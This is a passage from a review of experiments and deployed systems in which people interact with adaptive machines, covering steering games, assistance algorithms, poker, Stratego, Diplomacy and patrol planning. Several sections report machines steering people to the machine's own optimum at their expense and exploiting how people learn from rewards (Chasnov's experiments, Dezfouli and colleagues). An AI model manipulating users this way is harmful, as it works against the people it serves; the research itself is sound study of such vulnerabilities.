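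When α was 0, the machine stayed at its Nash action, and people's average action differed significantly from the Stackelberg prediction but not from the Nash prediction (P = 0.20). When α was 1, their average action differed significantly from the Nash prediction but not from the Stackelberg prediction (P = 0.49). The shift lowered people's costs, as the theory predicts for a leader. Both averages were within 0.02 of the corresponding prediction, although a non-significant difference does not prove equality.

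The person's task in these two conditions is simpler than the names of the equilibria suggest, because the machine's rule is fixed and the person only has to find the cursor position that makes the bar smallest.

Braun, Ortega and Wolpert (2009), in *Nash Equilibria in Multi-Agent Motor Interactions*, turned the prisoner's dilemma and a rope-pulling game into movement tasks. Most pairs of people settled on Nash equilibria, while people who played both sides, one with each hand, found the cooperative solution.

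In 2024, Isa and colleagues repeated the speed test with actions of one or two dimensions. The cost functions put the person's action at −0.25 in the Nash equilibrium and 0.25 in the Stackelberg equilibrium. A separate group of 30 people played each of the three versions of the game, with their cost shown as the size of a circle. When both the person and the machine had two-dimensional actions, people played near the Nash equilibrium at a rate α of 0.001, about halfway between the two equilibria at 0.01, and near the Stackelberg equilibrium at 0.1. The machine's cost was lowest at the middle rate, which fits the earlier calculation in which the machine did best at an intermediate speed.

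A fourth group of 30 saw a heat map around the cursor instead, with lighter dots where their cost would be lower if the machine's action stayed the same. As the machine sped up, play again moved from Nash towards Stackelberg, but it was generally closer to Nash than with the circle. Someone who follows the map treats the machine's action as fixed, which is how a player reaches a Nash equilibrium. More information about their own costs may therefore have kept people from the Stackelberg equilibrium, which was better for them.

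However, the two displays also ran at different speeds, with 60 steps a second for the circle and 24 for the map. If the machine updated once per step, as the published algorithm indicates, a machine with an α of 0.01 completed 45% of its adjustment in a second with the circle and 21% with the map. A slower machine also moves play towards Nash, so the map may not account for the whole difference.

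### Estimating the person's reactions

In the second experiment, Chasnov and colleagues used the conjecture method, in which the machine estimates how the person reacts and adjusts the slope of its rule accordingly. Each estimate came from a pair of 20-second trials.

Chasnov and colleagues report a significant shift from the Stackelberg equilibrium towards consistent conjectures in the two sides' rules, but not in their actions. By the last round, neither side's slope differed significantly from the prediction (P = 0.13 for the machine and 0.31 for the person). Both actions had moved significantly away from the Stackelberg point but were still significantly short of their predicted values (P = 0.02 for each), with the person's average action about two-thirds of the way there.

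The change lowered the person's cost and raised the machine's, again as predicted.

### Steering people to the machine's optimum

In the third experiment, the machine adjusted the slope of its rule by gradient descent, as described earlier, comparing its own cost in pairs of 20-second trials. The rule always passed through the machine's optimum, where h and m are both 0, so the machine only had to find a slope at which the person would choose to stay there.

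Over ten rounds, the machine's average cost fell from about 0.02 to 0.004, while the person's cost was predicted to rise from 0.080 to 0.096. Both actions moved significantly away from the Stackelberg point, and by the end neither differed significantly from the machine's optimum (P = 0.07 for the person and 0.06 for the machine). The slope stayed significantly above the predicted 5/11.

These results appear to come from 10 observations, although the paper reports 20 participants. The ratio of each test statistic to its effect size depends on the number of observations, and both the ratios and the P-values are consistent with 10. With 20 observations and the same average and spread, the remaining distance from the machine's optimum would have been statistically significant. The move away from the Stackelberg point is large enough to be convincing with either sample size, but the claim that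 play reached the machine's optimum is weaker. In the first experiment, the ratios imply 40 observations, which suggests that the analysis treated each person's two trials as independent.

Follow-up experiments gave similar results. In a test with 20 people, play still moved to the machine's optimum when the machine began with a slope of 0. In another test, with 18 people, it did so when the researchers placed the optimum at different points on a grid. They also repeated all three experiments with non-quadratic cost functions, using 20 people for each, and play shifted in the predicted directions.

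People could have resisted the machine by keeping the cursor at 0.2 whatever it did. The machine's cost would then have been lowest at a slope of 1, where it started, so its slope would not have changed and the person would have kept the Stackelberg cost of 0.080. The participants had little chance of working this out, because they did not know the machine's goal and each small movement towards 0 immediately shortened the bar. Their pay also did not depend on the result.

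Chasnov and colleagues acknowledge that people could reduce the machine's advantage by reasoning about its strategy, and that the machine could then reason a step further, but they did not see this escalation. Their experiments show that people can quickly find the lowest point of a smooth cost curve while the machine's rule stays fixed. The experiments do not test how people respond once they understand that a machine is choosing the curve for its own benefit.

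### Helping a person reach their own optimum

A machine can also use rules of this kind to help. Isa, Ratliff and Burden (2025), in *A Learning Algorithm That Attains the Human Optimum*, designed one for cases where the machine has no goal of its own and does not know the person's. An exoskeleton, for example, should reduce the effort of walking but usually cannot measure that effort. The machine sees only actions, never costs. It keeps an estimate of the best pair of actions and improves it as follows:

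1. It holds its own action at its current estimate, and takes the person's response as the new estimate for h.
2. It lets its action rise and fall one for one with the person's. The value of m that the person brings about becomes the new estimate for m.
3. It repeats both trials with the new estimates.

In the experiment, the shared cost was ½h² + ½m², which is lowest when both actions are 0. Suppose the machine's estimate is 0 for h and 0.6 for m. If the machine holds m at 0.6, the person chooses h = 0, and the cost is 0.18. If it instead follows the rule m = h + 0.6, the person does best by choosing h = −0.3, which lowers m to 0.3 and the cost to 0.09. The person's choice gives the machine the direction in which to adjust m, without any message. The new estimate for m is 0.3, and the error halves again in every later round.

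The researchers tested a version with one-dimensional actions on 80 people, ten at each of eight starting points. After ten rounds, the machine's estimates had converged on the optimum, closely matching a simulation in which the person always best-responds. The estimates also converged in three further versions, each with 20 people and two-dimensional actions on one or both sides. Trials in which the person controlled two dimensions lasted 25 seconds instead of 10 because people found them harder.

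Participants had to pass practice trials by getting close to the lowest cost, and the researchers excluded anyone who failed five times. This is a reasonable check on attention, but it also removes people who are poor at finding their best response, and the algorithm relies on good responses. The researchers name the prescribed cost as a key limitation. A real user's preferences may be harder to act on than a cost shown as the size of a circle, and may change during use.

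*Achieving Alignment Through Adaptive Play* (Isa, Burden and Ratliff, 2026) proves that a later version converges for a broader class of smooth costs. A poster by Isa (2026) with the same title outlines the result. The helper commits to a rule, the other player adapts to it for a number of steps, and the helper then tries a new rule that passes through the point they reached. The expected excess cost shrinks by at least a constant factor each round if the other player optimises without noise. Noisy responses let it shrink only to a floor, so a person's errors limit how precisely the machine can help. Making the helper respond more strongly speeds up progress but raises that floor.

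Other assistance systems estimate the person's cost function directly. *Model predictive game control for personalized and targeted interactive assistance* describes a robot that does this while helping with wrist movements. Twenty people alternated between two-minute trials with the robot and one-minute trials without it. For a representative participant, the robot's estimates settled in about 20 seconds. The robot's explicit model of the person can be wrong in ways that the action-only method avoids.

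### Predicting an opponent's next move

In competitive games, a machine can exploit patterns in a person's choices. Early machines played matching pennies, a game in which no machine can gain an edge over a person who chooses at random. David Hagelbarger built one at Bell Labs in the early 1950s, and Claude Shannon then built a simpler one. Shannon's machine distinguished eight situations by whether the person had won or lost each of the last two rounds and whether they had changed their choice in between. If the person had reacted the same way the last two times a situation came up, the machine predicted the same reaction again. Otherwise it chose at random. Hagelbarger's machine won 5,218 of 9,795 rounds, or 53%, against visitors and colleagues. Over so many rounds, luck alone would almost never produce even this small advantage.

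Griessinger, Coricelli and Khamassi, in *Belief over Reward in Human and AI Competition*, studied whether people can anticipate an opponent that learns. They compared three learning rules of increasing sophistication: reinforcement learning, fictitious play, and an "influence" model, in which a player also predicts how their own moves will change the opponent's behavior.

In the game, each player has one action with a top payoff of 100 points. In equilibrium, Player 1 chooses that action two-thirds of the time, while Player 2 chooses theirs only one-third of the time. Both players earn the same average amount in equilibrium, but Player 2 has to resist the temptation of the 100-point action. In simulations, Player 2 needed a much more sophisticated learning rule to keep up with Player 1.

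First, 64 students in Lyon played each other in two blocks of 100 rounds. Player 2 chose the tempting action 48% of the time in the first block and 45% in the second, and only 15% of the students in that role outscored their opponents. The influence model best described most participants, while simpler models best described almost a third. Experience-weighted attraction, the learning model used in the earlier simulations, did no better than the influence model.

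Another 76 students in Trento then played 100 rounds against a program that used fictitious play and 100 against one that used the influence model. The students knew their opponent was an adaptive algorithm. The researchers gave both programs the average parameters they had estimated from the Lyon students, so neither program was superhuman.

Students playing as Player 1 won more points and played closer to equilibrium against the simpler program. For students playing as Player 2, the choice of program made no detectable difference to either measure. How well people do against an adapting machine therefore depends partly on their role in the game. However, the two programs cover only a small range of ability, and results against a program fitted to average human learning are weak evidence of how people would do against one designed to win.

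Adaptation can also make a machine harder to learn about. *Evaluating Models of Human Behavior* describes an experiment in which people attacked three kinds of computer defender. One used a fixed strategy, another randomised according to a game-theoretic solution, and the third adapted to what it observed. People had the most trouble learning against the adaptive defender, followed by the randomised one. Two models best reproduced the attackers' behaviour. One was a version of Thompson sampling, which chooses each option roughly in proportion to its estimated chance of being the best, and the other was a model in which people rely on memories of similar situations.

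### Steering choices by timing rewards

Chasnov's machine steered people by changing how it reacted to their actions, while the machines in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making* (Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan, 2020) steered them by choosing when to reward them. In one task, people repeatedly picked a square on the left or right of a screen, then saw a smiling face if they got a reward and a sad face if they didn't. Before each choice, the machine secretly set whether each square would give a reward. The machine was meant to make people prefer one square, the target, but it had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square over the whole task, so it couldn't give the target more.

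The researchers first fitted a neural network to the choices of 484 people who had done an ordinary version of the task. They then used reinforcement learning to train the machine against this simulated person, since training it directly on people would have taken too long. During the experiment, the network received each participant's choices and rewards, and the machine used the network's internal state to choose its next action.

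The machine exploited the fact that people see only the reward for the square they choose. It tended to put rewards on the target when the network predicted that the person would pick the target, and on the other square when the network predicted that the person would avoid that square. People therefore missed many of the rewards that counted towards the other square's quota.

The machine got 157 people recruited online to choose the target 70% of the time, compared with 76% for the simulated person and the 50% that equal rewards might suggest. About three-quarters of the machine's effect therefore carried over to real people, even though the simulated person was a model that had learned only from ordinary versions of the task. This is stronger evidence than the simulations in which the simulated person matched the machine's assumptions exactly.

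Dezfouli and colleagues also report success in a response inhibition test and a social exchange game. In the game, they trained one version of the machine to enforce a fair outcome, so the same method can be used for different goals.

The machine had much more control than an ordinary opponent, because it chose the person's payoffs round by round. It also had records of hundreds of people doing almost the same task. A website that decides what to show each visitor may have both advantages, but a program that plays an unfamiliar game with someone would have neither.

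### Cooperating with a machine

In cooperative games, a machine has to be predictable enough for people to trust it but must not let them take advantage of it. Jacob Crandall, Mayada Oudah and colleagues addressed this problem in *Cooperating with machines* (2018) with an algorithm that switches between ready-made strategies according to how well each is working, and can send short messages to its partner. In repeated games where the players' interests partly conflict, it cooperated with people about as often as people cooperated with each other. Messages matter because players who only observe each other's moves may take a long time to tell a mistake from a betrayal.

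People also seem to put more effort into playing with a partner that can learn. In the stag hunt, two hunters can catch a valuable stag together or a less valuable hare alone. *A dynamic, embodied paradigm to investigate the role of serotonin in decision-making* had people play this game on a board with a learning agent and with four agents that followed set strategies. Two of these always hunted the same animal, one acted at random, and one repeated whatever had just worked. People took significantly longer over each move with the learning agent and, in games they lost, also took longer routes across the board. The researchers suggest that people were trying to guide the agent towards the stag. If so, they were teaching their partner as well as responding to it, which none of the simple learning rules in the earlier simulations could do.

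In *Suggestion-Based Assistance of Suboptimal Users*, Dieckow and Murena (2026) study an assistant that can only suggest actions, which the user may reject. They show that suggesting the best action for the task can leave the user worse off than no help. For example, a good first step is of little use if the user will ignore the advice about the second. Their assistant therefore estimates how likely the user is to accept a suggestion and what the user will do otherwise. They tested it in a toy environment, where describing a user with a few parameters is easier than it would be in practice.

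Researchers have also trained a robot to account for mutual adaptation with its partner in a version of the cooking game Overcooked that requires teamwork. The robot uses level-2 reasoning, which means it models its partner as responding to it. When paired with new adaptive partners, it succeeded more often than existing methods did.

An assistant can also limit a person's options without choosing for them. *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (2025) tested this in a game about containing wildfires, where a program narrowed the available actions and the person picked from the rest. With the right amount of freedom, people scored significantly higher than people or the program did alone (P = 0.01). This suggests that people and the program made different mistakes, since otherwise the combination would not have outperformed the program. The researchers used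 a learning algorithm to find the right amount over many plays, but they set it for the group, so it may not suit each individual.

### When people know that the opponent is a machine

Models in this field usually describe a person by a learning rule or noise parameter that does not depend on who the opponent is. That assumption fails if people play differently because they are facing a machine. In 2021, Christoph March reviewed economic experiments with computer players and concluded that people tend to act more selfishly and more rationally towards them than towards other people. People could also often exploit the computer players. But these players often used simple or fixed strategies, so this is weak evidence about how people would fare against a strong learning system.

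Griessinger and colleagues found signs of a similar change. Their participants scored about the same against programs as others had against people. However, among strategic learners in the role of Player 1, estimated sophistication was higher against the programs. This comparison is between students in Lyon and students in Trento, so differences between the two groups could also explain the higher estimate.

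In older experiments with 2×2 games whose only equilibrium is mixed, people played in much the same way against different types of opponent, including learning algorithms. The algorithms detected opportunities to earn more but reacted too weakly to profit from them. People may have had little reason to adjust, because the algorithms barely exploited their mistakes.

People have more definite expectations about a machine's abilities when it is a language model. In *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (2025), Darija Barak and Miguel Costa-Gomes had the same people play a number-guessing game for money against other people and against language models. As in the two-thirds game described earlier, the winning guess was the one closest to a fraction of the average. People chose significantly lower numbers against the language models, mainly because more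 of them chose 0, the Nash equilibrium. Most of the change came from people who were good at strategic reasoning. Those who chose 0 said they expected the models to reason well and, more surprisingly, to cooperate.

Each person faced both kinds of opponent, so differences between groups cannot explain the result. The expectation could still be mistaken. None of the language models that Trencsenyi and colleagues tested chose 0, and in a game with several players 0 is too low against such opponents. A person who is told that the opponent is a language model may therefore move closer to equilibrium and earn less.

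## Evidence from expert matches and deployed systems

Expert matches and deployed systems involve people with years of practice or a great deal at stake, while people in laboratory experiments usually play an unfamiliar game for an hour or less and have little to lose. Researchers have less control outside the laboratory, and sometimes can't see everything the other side did.

### DeepStack, Libratus and the role of luck

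Poker players measure results in big blinds per 100 hands. The big blind is the larger of two compulsory bets, and the small blind is half as large. In a two-player game, the players alternate between the two, so someone who always folds loses up to 75 big blinds per 100 hands. A strong professional wins about 5 big blinds per 100 hands, according to *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026).

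In late 2016, Matej Moravčík and colleagues had 33 professionals play two-player no-limit Texas hold'em against a program called DeepStack. Over 44,852 hands, DeepStack won 49 big blinds per 100. Only 11 of the professionals completed the requested 3,000 hands. In January 2017, Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm's program Libratus faced stronger opposition in four leading specialists in the two-player game. The specialists shared $200,000 according to their results. Libratus won 14.7 big blinds per 100 over 120,000 hands.

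The matches had to be long because luck dominates short ones. Brown and Sandholm put the probability of getting a result like theirs by luck at 0.02%, which implies a standard error of about 4 big blinds per 100 hands. Confirming an edge of 5 big blinds per 100 hands, typical of a strong professional, would take more than 300,000 hands at the usual significance level.

A statistical method called AIVAT removes much of the luck from match results. If a player receives two aces, for example, AIVAT subtracts roughly what aces win on average, so the score mostly reflects how the player used them. It makes similar corrections for a program's own random choices. The corrections average zero, so they favour neither side. They left DeepStack's margin almost unchanged but increased its distance from zero from just over 4 standard errors to more than 20. Provost and colleagues report that AIVAT needs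 a tenth as many hands for the same precision.

Guessing the opponent's cards was not enough for either program, and each also had to work out how it would play the other hands it might hold. *Look-Ahead Reasoning with a Learned Model in Imperfect Information Games* (Kubíček and Lisý, 2025) gives the example of a player who holds two kings. If a program considered only situations in which it has kings, it would in effect assume that the opponent knows about them, and it could mispredict the opponent's replies. Texas hold'em has 1,326 possible private hands, few enough to make this calculation practical.

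DeepStack repeated this calculation at every decision. It tracked how likely it would have been to make the same moves with each possible hand, and how much the opponent could expect to win with each of theirs. It then ran a form of counterfactual regret minimisation a few moves ahead, using a neural network to estimate what each hand was worth beyond that point.

Libratus started with a precomputed strategy for a simplified version of the game and calculated a more detailed one during the later betting rounds. Overnight, it filled gaps in the precomputed strategy, giving priority to bet sizes the professionals had often used. These additions were meant to bring the strategy closer to equilibrium, not to exploit the professionals' mistakes. Fortune (2019) reported that Pluribus, a later program for games with several players, built on the same techniques.

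### Stratego

Stratego has far more hidden information than poker. Each player secretly arranges 40 pieces, and a piece's type becomes known only when it fights an opposing piece. There are more than 10^33 possible arrangements, too many to consider one by one. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes how a program called DeepNash reached a top-three ranking on an internet platform that year, but the best human players remained stronger.

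Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, present Ataraxos, the first program to beat them. It learned only from self-play. To prevent the cycling that hidden information tends to cause, the researchers gradually reduced both the reward for randomness, which started high, and the size of the learning steps. Training cost a few thousand dollars, and its computing cost was about one five-hundredth of DeepNash's.

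Ataraxos deals with hidden pieces in four steps:

1. A neural network called the belief network, trained on the program's own games, estimates which types the opponent's pieces are likely to be.
2. The program draws possible boards according to those estimates.
3. It plays out each candidate move on these boards, up to 40 moves ahead, using its own strategy for both sides.
4. It shifts probability towards the moves that did best, without straying far from its trained strategy, and picks a move at random from the result.

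In the match described below, this took about 1.3 seconds per move. Sokota and colleagues compared versions of the program by Elo rating, a standard measure of playing strength. Without search, the program scored 2095. Search raised this to 2218 with the belief network, and to 2148 when the program treated all arrangements of the hidden pieces as equally likely. When they removed the pull towards the trained strategy in step 4, the rating fell to 1733. The search assumes that the opponent will play like the program, and without the pull it relies too heavily on that assumption.

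The belief network makes the same assumption. If a person always hid the flag in the same corner, Ataraxos would not learn this during a match.

Ataraxos's main opponent was Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion. Over three weeks, Ataraxos won 15 games, drew 4 and lost 1. Niemeijer received $1,000 plus $100 for each win and $50 for each draw, and knew that the program would not adapt, so had 20 games to look for a weakness. If the games were independent, an evenly matched program would have a probability below 0.03% of doing this well, but Sokota and colleagues point out that they were not, because people change their strategies between games. Ataraxos also won 38 of 40 games against attendees at the 2025 world championship.

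### Fog-of-war chess and Generals.io

In fog-of-war chess, players see only their own pieces and the squares those pieces can move to. A player wins by capturing the king, and nobody announces check. *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2025) describes Obscuro, a program that plays this game.

Obscuro keeps a list of every position consistent with what it has seen, usually up to a million, and takes a random sample of no more than a few hundred. The opponent may be considering quite different positions, and may also wonder which ones Obscuro is considering. Following this chain of reasoning to the end could bring in 10^18 positions. Obscuro stops early by leaving out any position that it knows the opponent knows it has ruled out. It then finds an approximate equilibrium of the small game that remains, extends the most relevant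 lines of play and repeats until its time runs out. It judges the positions at the end of each line with an ordinary chess engine, which assumes that both players see the whole board.

In theory, leaving out positions can produce errors, but Zhang and Sandholm say the approach often works well in practice. Obscuro also limits its randomness. It chooses among at most three moves, and randomizes only when it estimates that its strategy is safe. It scored 70% against a version without this limit, but that version was not designed to exploit predictable play, so the test does not show whether a patient human opponent could do so.

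Obscuro beat the top-ranked player 16–4 in a match played over two days, so the player had one night to study the first ten games. It also won 97 of 100 games against other players. Zhang and Sandholm excluded 17 more games because of disconnections, early departures or deliberate losses. Even if all 17 counted as losses, Obscuro would have won 83%. Players started with three minutes each and gained two seconds per move. This is the usual speed for the game, but it leaves people little time to reason about what they can't see.

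Fast play also matters in Generals.io, a real-time strategy game with hidden information. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes a program trained for seven days on four graphics processors. The program came first in all ten weekly rankings during two months on the public ladder.

| Game | Opponent | Program's wins | Draws | Losses |
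|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stratego | Pim Niemeijer | 15 | 4 | 1 |
| Stratego | World championship attendees | 38 | 0 | 2 |
| Fog-of-war chess | Top-ranked player | 16 | 0 | 4 |
| Fog-of-war chess | Other players | 97 | 0 | 3 |
| Generals.io | One of the two strongest players | 189 | 0 | 67 |
| Generals.io | The other | 32 | 0 | 18 |

The last result is not conclusive on its own, because two equally skilled players would produce a gap at least this large about 6% of the time.

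In Liar's Poker, players bid on how many times a digit appears across everyone's hidden hands. Dewey, Botyánszki and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reasoning*, tested a self-play program, Solly, against seven experienced players who had competed on Wall Street in the 1980s and 1990s. In simplified versions of the game, Solly won 48% and 55% of hands against one opponent and 54% against two, over 100 hands in each test. None of these results differs significantly from even play. Dewey and colleagues conclude that Solly plays at an elite level, but a test of 100 hands would often miss a moderate difference in skill. A program trained to beat Solly won 56% of 1,000 hands in the smallest version.

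### Language models at poker

Provost and colleagues tested general-purpose language models against GTO Wizard AI, their employer's poker program, which approximates an equilibrium. Each model played 5,000 hands without special training or tools. GPT-4 lost 136 big blinds per 100 hands, far more than a player who always folds would lose. GPT-5.3, released less than three years later, lost 16 big blinds per 100 hands.

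*PokerSkill* (Li, Wang and Huang, May 2026) gave language models written advice from expert players. At each decision, a program identified the type of situation, retrieved the relevant advice and ruled out some unsuitable actions. The models' losses to GTO Wizard AI fell by about half or more.

| Model | Loss without advice | Loss with advice |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 13.2 | 5.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 20.4 | 8.0 |
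| Claude Opus 4.7 | 17.0 | 8.7 |

Losses are in big blinds per 100 hands. Slumbot, a specialised program that won the last Annual Computer Poker Competition, in 2018, lost 19.4 to the same opponent. The language models therefore seem to outperform Slumbot when given advice. The people who wrote the advice drew on what they had learned from equilibrium-solving programs, but the language models had no access to such a program during play. Models released since May may do even better.

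Some errors were basic, such as GPT-5.3 misreading its own cards in about 2% of hands, for instance by treating two cards of different suits as the same suit. *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?* identifies three recurring flaws: reliance on rules of thumb, misunderstanding of facts, and actions that contradict the model's own reasoning.

The language models also randomise too little, but these tests can't measure how much they could lose by it, because GTO Wizard AI does not adapt to its opponents. A predictable player may lose nothing extra against equilibrium play, like the timid player in Kuhn poker. An adaptive opponent might win considerably more from the same models.

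Records of human play may be part of the reason. *Solver-Guided Reasoning for Mixed-Equilibrium Strategies* (2026) notes that they mostly show a single action in each situation, not the probability of each possible action, and that people often depart from equilibrium to exploit each other. Training language models instead on explanations built from equilibrium solutions cut the average distance between their action probabilities and the equilibrium probabilities from 0.211 to 0.100.

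### Winning without a model of human error

DeepStack, Libratus, Ataraxos and Obscuro all beat experts without a model of how people make mistakes. Because an equilibrium strategy is safe in a two-player zero-sum game, a program that plays close enough to one can rely on its opponent's mistakes to win. In games this complicated, even champions make enough mistakes to lose. The programs might have won by more if they had modelled their opponents, and Zhang and Sandholm suggest that predicting which positions an opponent would reach could make Obscuro stronger.

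Beating experts does not prove that a program is close to equilibrium, because a person has only a few dozen games, or a few thousand poker hands, in which to find a weakness. In 2016 Viliam Lisý and Michael Bowling used a simple automated method to show that an ideal opponent could win more from several leading poker programs than from a player who always folds. The same method found no way to beat DeepStack. Kubíček and Lisý add that programs that do not search during play are usually very exploitable.

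### Diplomacy and human-anchored training

This approach fails in games where a program needs other people's cooperation. In Diplomacy, seven players command the great powers of Europe before the First World War. They write their orders in secret, then reveal and carry them out simultaneously. A player can rarely advance without another's support, so players form alliances in private and sometimes betray them. With seven players, an equilibrium strategy no longer guarantees a minimum result, because the others may follow a different equilibrium or join forces against one player. Evidence from Diplomacy therefore applies only indirectly to a game between one person and one machine.

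In 2021 Anton Bakhtin and colleagues trained a program called DORA to play Diplomacy without messages, using only self-play. It became superhuman in a two-player variant. In the seven-player game, DORA did poorly among programs trained on human games, and those programs did poorly among copies of DORA. The researchers concluded that the two groups had learned incompatible equilibria. This evidence came mainly from programs that imitated people, not from people.

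Athul Paul Jacob and colleagues proposed a remedy in 2022, a method called piKL. It starts with a neural network trained on records of human games, which gives the probability h(a) that a person would take each action a. The program then looks for the strategy that maximises:

expected payoff − T × (divergence of the strategy from h)

The divergence is the Kullback–Leibler measure that Zhao and colleagues used to compare predictions with data. For given expected payoffs, the best strategy is:

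probability of action a = h(a) × exp(payoff of a / T) / sum of h × exp(payoff / T) over all available actions

The parameter T sets how strongly the program is anchored to human play, and a larger T gives payoff less weight. It appears as λ in the original papers, but the λ of the logit rule has the opposite effect. If people were equally likely to take every action, the formula would be the logit rule with λ = 1/T.

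Suppose a player can support an ally, hold position or attack the ally, with expected payoffs of 0.30, 0.25 and 0.40. The probabilities of these actions, estimated from human records, are 70%, 25% and 5%.

| T | Support ally | Hold | Attack ally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite (imitation) | 70% | 25% | 5% |
| 0.1 | 71% | 15% | 14% |
| 0.03 | 33% | 2% | 65% |
| Near 0 (payoff only) | 0% | 0% | 100% |

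At moderate values of T, the program avoids poor moves that people sometimes make but follows conventions that other players expect. Payoffs depend on the other players' moves, so piKL repeatedly updates a strategy for each player, much as regret minimisation does. Jacob and colleagues found that the resulting strategy predicted human moves in Diplomacy as well as pure imitation did, while playing much better.

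Bakhtin and colleagues then built this anchoring into self-play training. Their program, Diplodocus, drew T from a range of values to model differences in how closely other players followed human habits. It used small values of T to choose its own moves. Two versions of Diplodocus ranked first and third in 200 games without messages, which involved 62 people of widely varying skill.

Later in 2022, researchers at Meta presented Cicero, which combined piKL with a language model that negotiated in writing. In 40 anonymous online games with 82 people, Cicero scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10% of those who played more than one game. The researchers did not enter a version without anchoring in these games, so the result does not show how much of Cicero's success came from piKL.

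Sokota and colleagues also applied their methods to Hanabi, a cooperative card game, and set new records for teams of two to five programs. DORA's results are a reason not to assume that such a program would cooperate equally well with a person.

### Patrols planned against people who err

In security games, the defender uses a model of human error. The defender has too few patrols to cover every site, so it commits to a probability of guarding each one. An attacker observes the pattern and chooses a target. *A Survey of Decision Making in Adversarial Games* (Li, Meng and colleagues, 2022) describes two deployed systems based on this idea. ARMOR has scheduled random checkpoints on roads into Los Angeles International Airport since 2007, and PROTECT assigns US Coast Guard patrols in Boston, New York and Los Angeles.

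ARMOR's planners assumed a rational attacker, whereas PROTECT's designers assumed that attackers give a quantal response, which makes the best patrol plan a quantal Stackelberg equilibrium. They had some experimental support from a 2011 study in which Rong Yang and colleagues had people play attackers in an online game, choosing which of several guarded gates to enter. Plans that allowed for noisy choice protected the gates better than plans designed for a perfectly rational attacker.

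Attacks on ports are so rare that the absence of one is almost no evidence of whether the patrols work. The evaluation of PROTECT therefore relied on simulations, expert opinion and mock attackers, none of which can show how a real attacker would choose a target.

Ordinary quantal response assumes that attackers combine the chance of capture, the reward and the penalty into an expected payoff. In 2013 Thanh Nguyen and colleagues proposed subjective utility quantal response (SUQR), in which attackers weigh the three separately:

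appeal of a site = w₁ × probability that it is guarded + w₂ × reward + w₃ × penalty

The probability of attacking a site is proportional to exp(appeal). The penalty is a negative number, and researchers estimate the weights from people's choices. In this example, the weights are −10, 0.4 and 0.2:

| | Site A | Site B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that it is guarded | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Reward if unguarded | 8 | 3 |
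| Penalty if guarded | −2 | −2 |
| Expected payoff of attacking | 2 | 2 |
| Probability of attack, logit rule | 50% | 50% |
| Probability of attack, SUQR | 12% | 88% |

Both sites have the same expected payoff, so the logit rule predicts an even split for any λ. SUQR can represent people who avoid a heavily guarded site even when its reward makes up for the risk. A defender who trusted SUQR would move some patrols from A to B.

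MATCH, which James Pita and colleagues introduced in 2012, limits how much the defender can lose when an attacker departs from the best choice, and it does not try to predict the attacker's behavior. The smaller the attacker's own loss from the mistake, the less the defender is allowed to lose. MATCH had done better than plans based on ordinary quantal response, but SUQR did better than MATCH in the experiments of Nguyen and colleagues.

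These experiments mostly tested single encounters, whereas poachers return to the same park. In 2015 Debarun Kar and colleagues compared several models over repeated rounds. People recruited online acted as poachers choosing where to hunt on a map of a park, and returned for further rounds over several weeks. After each round, the researchers refitted each model to the attacks so far and used it to plan the next patrols.

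Kar and colleagues found two weaknesses in SUQR and its variants in this setting. The models left out the effect of experience, although participants tended to return to places like those where they had succeeded and avoid places like those where they had failed. Participants also saw only some combinations of risk and reward in the early rounds, so collecting more data on attacks against the same patrol plan did not make the models reliable for other combinations. Their own model, SHARP, accounted for both problems and protected the animals better than the competing models.

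SHARP also allowed for attackers treating probabilities as larger or smaller than they are. The fitted curves showed people underweighting small chances of being caught and overweighting large ones, the opposite of the usual pattern in prospect theory. Parameters borrowed from studies of gambling may therefore be wrong for attackers, even if the general form of the model is right.

### Field tests against poachers

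Researchers next tested predictions against real poachers in Queen Elizabeth National Park in Uganda. Rangers there search for snares and other signs of poaching only along their patrol routes, and they miss some. A record with no snares may mean that poachers stayed away or that nobody found the snares. In 2016, Nguyen and colleagues adapted quantal response to 12 years of these records by estimating both the probability that poachers attack an area and the probability that rangers detect the attack.

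A year later, Kar and colleagues compared 41 models on data from the park. An ensemble of decision trees, which makes no assumption about how poachers reason, predicted attacks better than the models based on quantal response. In a one-month trial, rangers used its predictions to patrol two areas they had seldom visited. They found a poached elephant and more than a dozen snares, including a roll of elephant snares that poachers had not yet set. The trial had no comparison areas, so rangers might have found as much in other rarely patrolled parts of the park.

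Shahrzad Gholami and colleagues ran a better test in 2017. For five months, rangers patrolled areas covering more than 450 square kilometres, some where a newer model predicted a lot of snaring and others where it predicted little. They found more snares and snared animals in the high-risk areas. This supports the predictions, but the test compared areas rather than methods of planning patrols, so it could not show whether a game-theoretic plan would have done better than the rangers' own judgement. It also could not show whether the patrols reduced poaching or moved it elsewhere.

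In 2020 Lily Xu and colleagues reported further field tests in Murchison Falls National Park in Uganda and Srepok Wildlife Sanctuary in Cambodia, where the predictions again held up. In some of their data, records without poaching outnumbered records of poaching 200 to 1. They calculated that accounting for uncertainty in the predictions when planning patrols would increase the number of snares found by an average of 30%. That figure comes from historical data and a model of where the snares were, not from comparing two groups of patrols in the field.

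## What the models imply when the machine is the stronger player

A poker program that misjudges how often people err wins less. The same mistake can do more harm in a program that works for a person, because it has to infer what the person wants from what they do. It pursues the wrong goal if it takes an error for a preference, and it may overrule someone who was right if it dismisses a real preference as an error. A machine that calculates better or knows more than the person will often disagree with them, and its model of the person determines how it handles each disagreement.

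### The assistance game

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a machine that serves a person without knowing their goal. A person and a robot receive the same payoff, which depends on a parameter θ describing what the person wants. Only the person knows θ. The robot starts with a probability for each possible value and updates them as it observes the person's actions. Researchers now call this an assistance game. It has imperfect information in Harsanyi's sense, because a chance move draws θ and only one player sees the result.

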